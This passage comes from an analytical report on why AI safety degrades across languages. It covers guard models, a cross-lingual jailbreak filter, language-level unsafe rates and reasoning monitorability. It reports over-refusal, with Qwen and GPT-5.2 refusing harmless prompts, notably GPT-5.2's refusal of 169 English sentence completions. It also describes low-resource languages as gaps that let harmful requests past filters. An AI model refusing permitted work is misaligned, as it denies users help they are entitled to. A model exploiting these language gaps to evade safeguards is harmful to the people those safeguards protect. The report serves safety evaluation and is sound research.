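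PolyGuard, a guard from a different team, had the same AUC as the larger Qwen3Guard in both languages. This does not prove that the two guards make the same mistakes, but both are built on Qwen models, which is a likely reason for a shared weakness. PolyGuard may also share errors with translators, because 1.47 million of its 1.91 million training examples were machine translations by NLLB and another open translator, Tower (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *PolyGuard*). If NLLB regularly confuses two words, PolyGuard may have learned the same confusion and would be a poor check on a pivot that uses NLLB.

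A simpler kind of second reader compares the message with a list of known attacks. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) used an embedding model to compare each incoming message, in its original language, with 13,811 harmful English prompts, and blocked the message if it was close enough to any of them. This method involves no translation or training.

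The filter worked well only against familiar attacks. It cut successful attacks by an average of 96.2% on one set of prompts, which was an easy test because it came from the same collection as the list, but by only 18.6% on the most varied set. With a setting that kept false alarms to about 1%, the filter caught only 20% to 26% of the harmful prompts in the first set and at most 6.4% in the most varied set. The large reduction on the first set must therefore have come from a much looser setting that blocked many more harmless messages.

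The researchers tested the filter only in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. In lower-resource languages, the embedding model itself may be the weak point, as it was for the phrases about mood in Indian languages. A filter like this could catch copied attacks in major languages with little computation, but there is no evidence yet that it would protect Igbo speakers.

### When two readers disagree

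Adding a second model is useful only if the developer has a sensible rule for when the two disagree. The table below combines a self-translating model with the smaller HaloGuard model. The self-translating model's error rates are invented, HaloGuard's are its rates for Indian languages, and the two models' errors are assumed to be independent.

| Rule | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked |
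|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 20% | 4% |
| Guard alone | 5.8% | 68.5% |
| Block if either objects | 1.2% | 69.8% |
| Block only if both object | 24.6% | 2.7% |

Blocking a request when either reader flags it stops nearly all harmful requests, but makes the system almost useless for honest speakers of these languages. If the two readers' errors overlapped as much as possible, this rule would let through 5.8% of harmful requests instead of 1.2%, no better than the guard alone. Blocking only when both readers flag a request avoids most false refusals but lets through more harmful requests than the model does by itself. Neither rule can make up for a guard that cannot distinguish harmless messages from harmful ones.

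A developer can instead treat disagreement as a reason to look more closely. *HaloGuard 1.0* suggests that an application could send uncertain prompts to a larger model or a human reviewer, or ask the user to clarify. With the error rates in the table, however, the two readers would disagree on 67% of harmless messages, far too many for people to review. With the guard's error rates for European languages, they would disagree on 19%. The approach is therefore more practical in languages where the guard makes fewer errors and further review is less necessary.

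Disagreement also doesn't show which model is wrong. While preparing training data, the guard's developers had a second model check whether translations of harmful prompts kept the original intent. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate. The developers turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

The best response to a disagreement depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If only one reader detects a sign of suicide risk, the model can answer the question and also ask how the person is, which does very little harm if the alarm is false. If the readers disagree about a medicine, the model can ask when the child took the last dose, preferably with an unambiguous question such as "How many hours ago did the child take it?"

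The user is often the best person to check an agent's translation, because the user knows what the instruction meant. The agent could ask for confirmation before it does anything irreversible. Translating its English back into Swahili does not always reveal a mistake, since a model that confuses two words in both directions may reproduce the user's original sentence. It is safer to show the user what the action will affect, such as the photos the agent is about to delete, so that they can spot the error without reading any English.

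## Whether measured safety follows translation quality

If safety fails where translation fails, a model should be least safe in the languages it translates worst. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* offers the most detailed evidence on this, with 1.9 million responses and a statistical model that separates several causes of an unsafe answer. The paper found that translation quality explains very little. But it measured how well the test prompts were translated, not how well the models themselves translate.

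### Separating the causes of an unsafe answer

The researchers used all 315 harmful requests in MultiJail, in English and nine other languages. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, at up to four settings for output randomness. Each of the resulting 61 configurations answered every prompt ten times. GPT-5.2 judged the answers. On a sample of 300, it agreed with each of two human evaluators at least 93% of the time about whether an answer was safe.

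A plain unsafe rate mixes several causes. The model may be careless in every language, the request may be hard to handle safely, or something may have gone wrong with that request in that language. To separate these, the study borrows item response theory from educational testing, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same exam results. Here the models are the students, and a safe response counts as a correct answer:

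P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ (theta) | How safe the model is in general |
| δ (delta) | The model's own advantage or disadvantage in this language |
| β (beta) | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ (gamma) | How much harder this language makes requests for all models |
| τ (tau) | The extra difficulty of this particular request in this language |
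| α (alpha) | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |
| σ (sigma) | The logistic function, which turns any number into a probability (0 becomes 50%) |

The first two terms represent the model's ability, and the next three represent the difficulty. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that θ is 1, β is −1 and α is 1. In English the bracket comes to 2, which gives an 88% chance of a safe answer. In Swahili, with δ at −0.3 and γ at 0.2, it comes to 1.5, or 82%. If the request also loses its most alarming word when translated into Swahili, τ might be 1.5, which brings the bracket to zero and the chance down to 50%. This example shows how one badly translated prompt can differ from other prompts in the same language.

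The formula predicted held-out responses with an AUC of 0.94 when it included τ and 0.89 when it didn't, so the gaps specific to one prompt in one language are real. The AUC was still 0.875 when a whole language was held out, so a model's general safety and a prompt's difficulty predict much of what happens in a language not used to fit the formula.

### How little translation quality explains

Worse translations tended to have a larger τ, but the correlation with automatic quality scores was only about −0.10. The study's headline figure, that translation quality explains about 1% of the variation in τ, is the square of that correlation. Native speakers also rated all 945 prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and their ratings correlated with τ at −0.01. Raw safety rates correlated slightly more strongly with translation quality, at 0.17 to 0.21 for COMET scores.

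The low correlation does not show that bad translations are harmless, because the speakers rated only 40 of the 945 prompts as poor or unintelligible. Having only one rater per language could weaken the correlation further, as could the fitting method, which pulls τ towards zero unless the data clearly support a gap.

The 40 poor translations had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for the good ones. Nearly all of that difference comes from six prompts, among them the mistranslated requests about hot-wiring a car and drugging a drink. Their τ values add up to 20.6, while the other 34 average about 0.08. Most of the poor translations therefore made no visible difference to safety, but a few made a very large one, as one would expect if a safety decision usually depends on one or two words.

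Most translations were good even in the 50 cases with the largest gaps in the three languages. Six were poor, about three times as many as chance would predict, but the speakers had rated at least 30 as perfect. The hot-wiring request had a τ of 8.2 in Bengali, where it was mistranslated, and 7.9 in Thai, where the translation was not among the six poor ones. Perhaps "hot-wire" is so closely tied to theft in English that models nearly always refuse, while an accurate Thai phrase sounds more like a question about starting a car.

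The researchers also report that large gaps cluster in physical crimes such as theft, which fits earlier findings that models represent physical concepts less consistently across languages. But the hot-wiring request alone accounts for about two thirds of the theft total among the 100 largest gaps, so the evidence about theft as a category is weak.

### Models that are least safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English: all 16 versions of Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five versions of Claude. These 22 are variants of only six models. The large differences between languages were in Grok, while DeepSeek's were small because its unsafe rate was about 3% overall.

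| Language | Unsafe answers from Grok |
|---|---|
| English | 22.0% |
| Javanese | 15.4% |
| Swahili | 14.7% |
| Bengali | 12.3% |

Most of this comes from the versions of Grok that don't reason before answering. They gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of English prompts and 18.8% of Bengali prompts, compared with 10.0% and 6.8% for the reasoning versions. The study does not report which language the reasoning was in.

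The researchers repeated the test on part of XSafety, whose translations came from a different process. Of 53 configurations, 22 were least safe in English, the same number as before. However, eight of these were GPT configurations that had not shown the pattern before, and eight Grok configurations that had shown it no longer did. The cause of the reversal is unknown, but it seems to depend on the prompts as well as the model.

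These results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of coupling, in which a model is always least safe where it is least capable. English needs no translation, and it is almost certainly the language these models know best. When the researchers read 300 pairs of prompts and responses, they found detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages. With Grok, as with Llama 3.3, translating a request into English could well make a harmful answer more likely.

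Some refusals might still reflect a failure to understand the request. To check this, the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's responses, such as a reply that it could not read the language. It found them in 2.2% of responses in the three low-resource languages, ranging from 0.7% in Bengali to 4.0% in Javanese. Excluding these responses changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point, and the English rate remained at least six points higher.

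The check could miss many misreadings, though, because its instructions were to count any refusal of a harmful request as a sign of understanding, even if Grok had misread the request. The 2.2% is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often Grok misreads.

After allowing for each language's overall effect, 44% of prompts in this study were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Javanese and Swahili are low-resource languages. Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, sometimes refusing and sometimes answering the same request.

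### The comparison that would test coupling

Coupling concerns how well a model translates the user's language into English. The study scored translations from English into the user's language, which were made before any model received the prompts. Every model was given the same Bengali text, so the quality score for that text cannot show that one model translates Bengali better than another.

In the formula, a weakness in one model's Bengali would mostly lower δ, and a weakness shared by all the models would raise γ. A test of coupling would measure how well each model translates from each language and compare that with δ and γ. A similar comparison gave a correlation of 0.951 for mathematics, but the study did not make one for safety, so the 1% figure neither establishes nor rules out coupling.

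AfriGuard, the African prompt set, comes closer because Azime and colleagues had the answers scored for safety, language quality and cultural understanding. They gave ten models harmful and harmless prompts in ten African languages and in English. The table shows scores out of 100 for six of the models.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
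|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

All ten models were less safe in African languages than in English, and those whose language quality fell most tended to lose the most safety. The correlation between the two drops is 0.87, calculated from the published scores. This is the best evidence here that safety and language ability fall together. GPT-5.6 Luna lost only two points, which suggests that the strongest models have nearly closed the gap.

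But part of that correlation comes from the scoring method. Azime and colleagues found many cases of what they call "incidental non-assistance", in which a model fails to help only because its reply is garbled or incomplete. Such a reply lowers both scores, even though it wouldn't help a criminal. If the safety score had penalized only harmful help, its correlation with language ability might have been much weaker. The language score also measures how well a model writes Hausa or Igbo, while self-translation into English depends first on how well it reads them.

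The researchers instead conclude from the garbled replies that a test counting every failure to help as a refusal will overestimate safety in these languages, because garbled replies are safe only by accident. After they trained a small model, Tiny Aya Earth, on examples of good answers and refusals in African languages and English, it gave fewer garbled replies and more proper refusals.

### Detecting harm without refusing

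Better translation helps most if models answer harmful requests because they fail to recognize the harm. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) tested this in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model built for English and the major Indian languages. It is a good model for studying self-translation because it writes most of its reasoning in English even when the request is in Hindi or Tamil.

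They calculated each language's harm direction inside the model using 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless counterpart, in English and five Indian languages. Aziz and colleagues used much the same method for other models. The directions were nearly the same in every language around the middle of the network. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between those languages and English.

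The model represents harm in Tamil much as it does in English, but it still answered some of the harmful requests. Kompella and Mahajan took requests in Indian languages that the model had answered and added the harm direction to its internal state at every step while it wrote. It then refused 65% of the harmful requests and only 4% of the harmless ones. With a random direction of the same strength, it refused about 13% of the harmful requests. Adding the harm direction only once had no lasting effect, so the signal has to persist while the model writes its answer.

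The model's processing of the languages also diverges towards the end of the network. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its 128 "experts", or small networks inside the larger one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the experts most associated with harm in English and those in the Indian languages fell from 0.43 in the middle layers to 0.03 in the last layer. This might explain how a refusal can work in one language and fail in another, although the evidence is only correlational.

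Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap is not a failure to detect harm. That slightly overstates their case, because the harm signal was at least one and a half times as large in English as in any of the Indian languages, and amplifying it restored many refusals. English might help by strengthening the signal, as in the models that Aziz and colleagues studied. But if the model already understands the Hindi, a more accurate translation has little to correct. The result agrees with the earlier experiment in which Qwen3-8B's unsafe rate barely moved when the model received its own reasoning about the English version of a request.

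AfriGuard contains a similar case. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a model adapted to African languages, had an F1 of 90.6 when labelling prompts in those languages as safe or unsafe, but scored only 55.1 for safety when answering them. The two scales differ, but the contrast suggests that the model often gives unsafe answers to requests it can label as harmful.

This evidence comes from languages that the models were built or adapted to read. Misreading may matter much more in a language that a model barely understands. But for Hindi or Tamil, better translation alone would probably leave much of the gap.

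### Refusing harmless requests

Coupling could also show up as over-refusal, since a model that is unsure what a message means may refuse it as a precaution. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* tested two small models on the same prompts in English and 11 other languages. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 6.4% of harmless questions in English and between 13.0% (Chinese) and 23.7% (Bengali) in the other languages. The questions were chosen to sound dangerous, so refusal rates in everyday use would be lower.

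Llama 3.1 8B had the opposite problem, refusing 97.5% of one set of unsafe prompts in English but only 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. The study also tested both models on maths problems, which allows a rough comparison of safety and ability in each language.

| Language | Llama: harmful requests refused | Llama: maths solved | Qwen: harmless requests refused | Qwen: maths solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
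| English | 94.0% | 44.0% | 6.4% | 74.0% |
| Chinese | 87.0% | 36.4% | 13.0% | 70.7% |
| Russian | 87.0% | 38.4% | 18.1% | 71.7% |
| Arabic | 85.0% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 84.0% | 31.0% | 19.8% | 62.0% |
| Persian | 82.0% | 32.0% | 22.9% | 62.0% |
| Turkish | 74.0% | 28.3% | 20.6% | 58.6% |

Qwen tended to refuse more harmless questions in the languages where it was worse at maths. The link was weaker for Llama, which did worst at maths in Arabic but refused far more harmful requests in Arabic than in Turkish. Most of these scores rest on about 100 prompts, so small differences mean little.

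Neither model has a separate reasoning stage, and both nearly always answered safety prompts in the user's language. Safety and ability can therefore decline together without any visible translation into English. A developer who sees the same pattern in a self-translating model cannot assume self-translation caused it.

Translation errors in the prompts probably explain only a small part of Llama's 28-point drop in refusals of unsafe prompts in Turkish. The researchers had another model label each prompt as harmful or harmless without seeing its other versions. Of the prompts it called harmful in English, it called 7.1% harmless in Turkish. The labelling model was unreliable, though, agreeing with the original labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts.

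Qwen also refused 60.0% of elaborate attempts to trick it in Bengali, compared with 18.9% in English. But it refused nearly four times as many harmless questions in Bengali as in English, so some of the difference may come from a general tendency to refuse.

In other models, English prompts set off the false refusals. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 4,900 unfinished sentences in English and Swahili, such as "A [person] is known for...", with different social groups filled in. GPT-5.2 refused to complete 169 of the English sentences, 104 of which concerned race or ethnicity, and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language.

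The paper reports a refusal rate of 17.8% for "Black person", but this looks like a share of all refusals (30 of the 169). Each description appeared in 50 templates, so 30 refusals would mean that GPT-5.2 refused 60% of the sentences about a Black person.

The Swahili prompts came from Google Translate, and native speakers found many faults in them, including bad grammar and an invented word for "Sikh". The researchers say the refusal result is entirely independent of translation quality, which can't be quite right, because a mistranslated group name might not trigger a refusal. Still, translation errors are unlikely to explain a difference of 169 to zero. GPT-5.2 seems to react to particular English words, so translating into English first could make it refuse harmless Swahili sentences that it would otherwise complete.

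GPT-5.2 answered every race and ethnicity prompt in Swahili, and its completions were not clearly more prejudiced than those in English. It produced stereotypes in 51.2% of the Swahili completions and 39.2% of the English ones, but the English total includes 104 refusals, which contain no stereotypes. There seem to have been about 600 such prompts in each language, so leaving out the refusals raises the English figure to about 47%.

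### Safety by language in developers' own reports

Developers could test whether safety follows translation quality in their own models much more easily than outsiders can, but their published safety results often combine languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives combined results for harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. In the Claude app, where Anthropic adds its own instructions, it gave harmless responses to 99.53% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the harmless ones.

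Each of these figures is a single rate for all seven languages. If the languages count equally, 94.67% could mean the model scored 96% in six of them and below 87% in the seventh. None of the seven is a low-resource language like Swahili or Igbo. According to the card, output quality varies by language, and the capability tests include two multilingual exam benchmarks. The card's table of contents lists no evaluation of which language the model reasons in or how well it translates a user's message.

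Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, from December 2025, also combines languages, reporting a multilingual safety change of +0.1% from Gemini 2.5 Flash "across multiple languages". A change this close to zero could result from an improvement in one language and a decline in another, and it does not show how safe either model was. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026.

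A model's reasoning may also become a less reliable guide to how it handles other languages. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a reasoning trace shows less of how a model reached its decision, an English translation at the start of the trace is weaker evidence that the model based its decision on that translation.

With a few extra columns in its results table, a system card could support a direct test of whether safety follows translation quality. For each language, the table would give the unsafe rate, the over-refusal rate, a score for the model's own translation into English, and the share of its reasoning that was in English.
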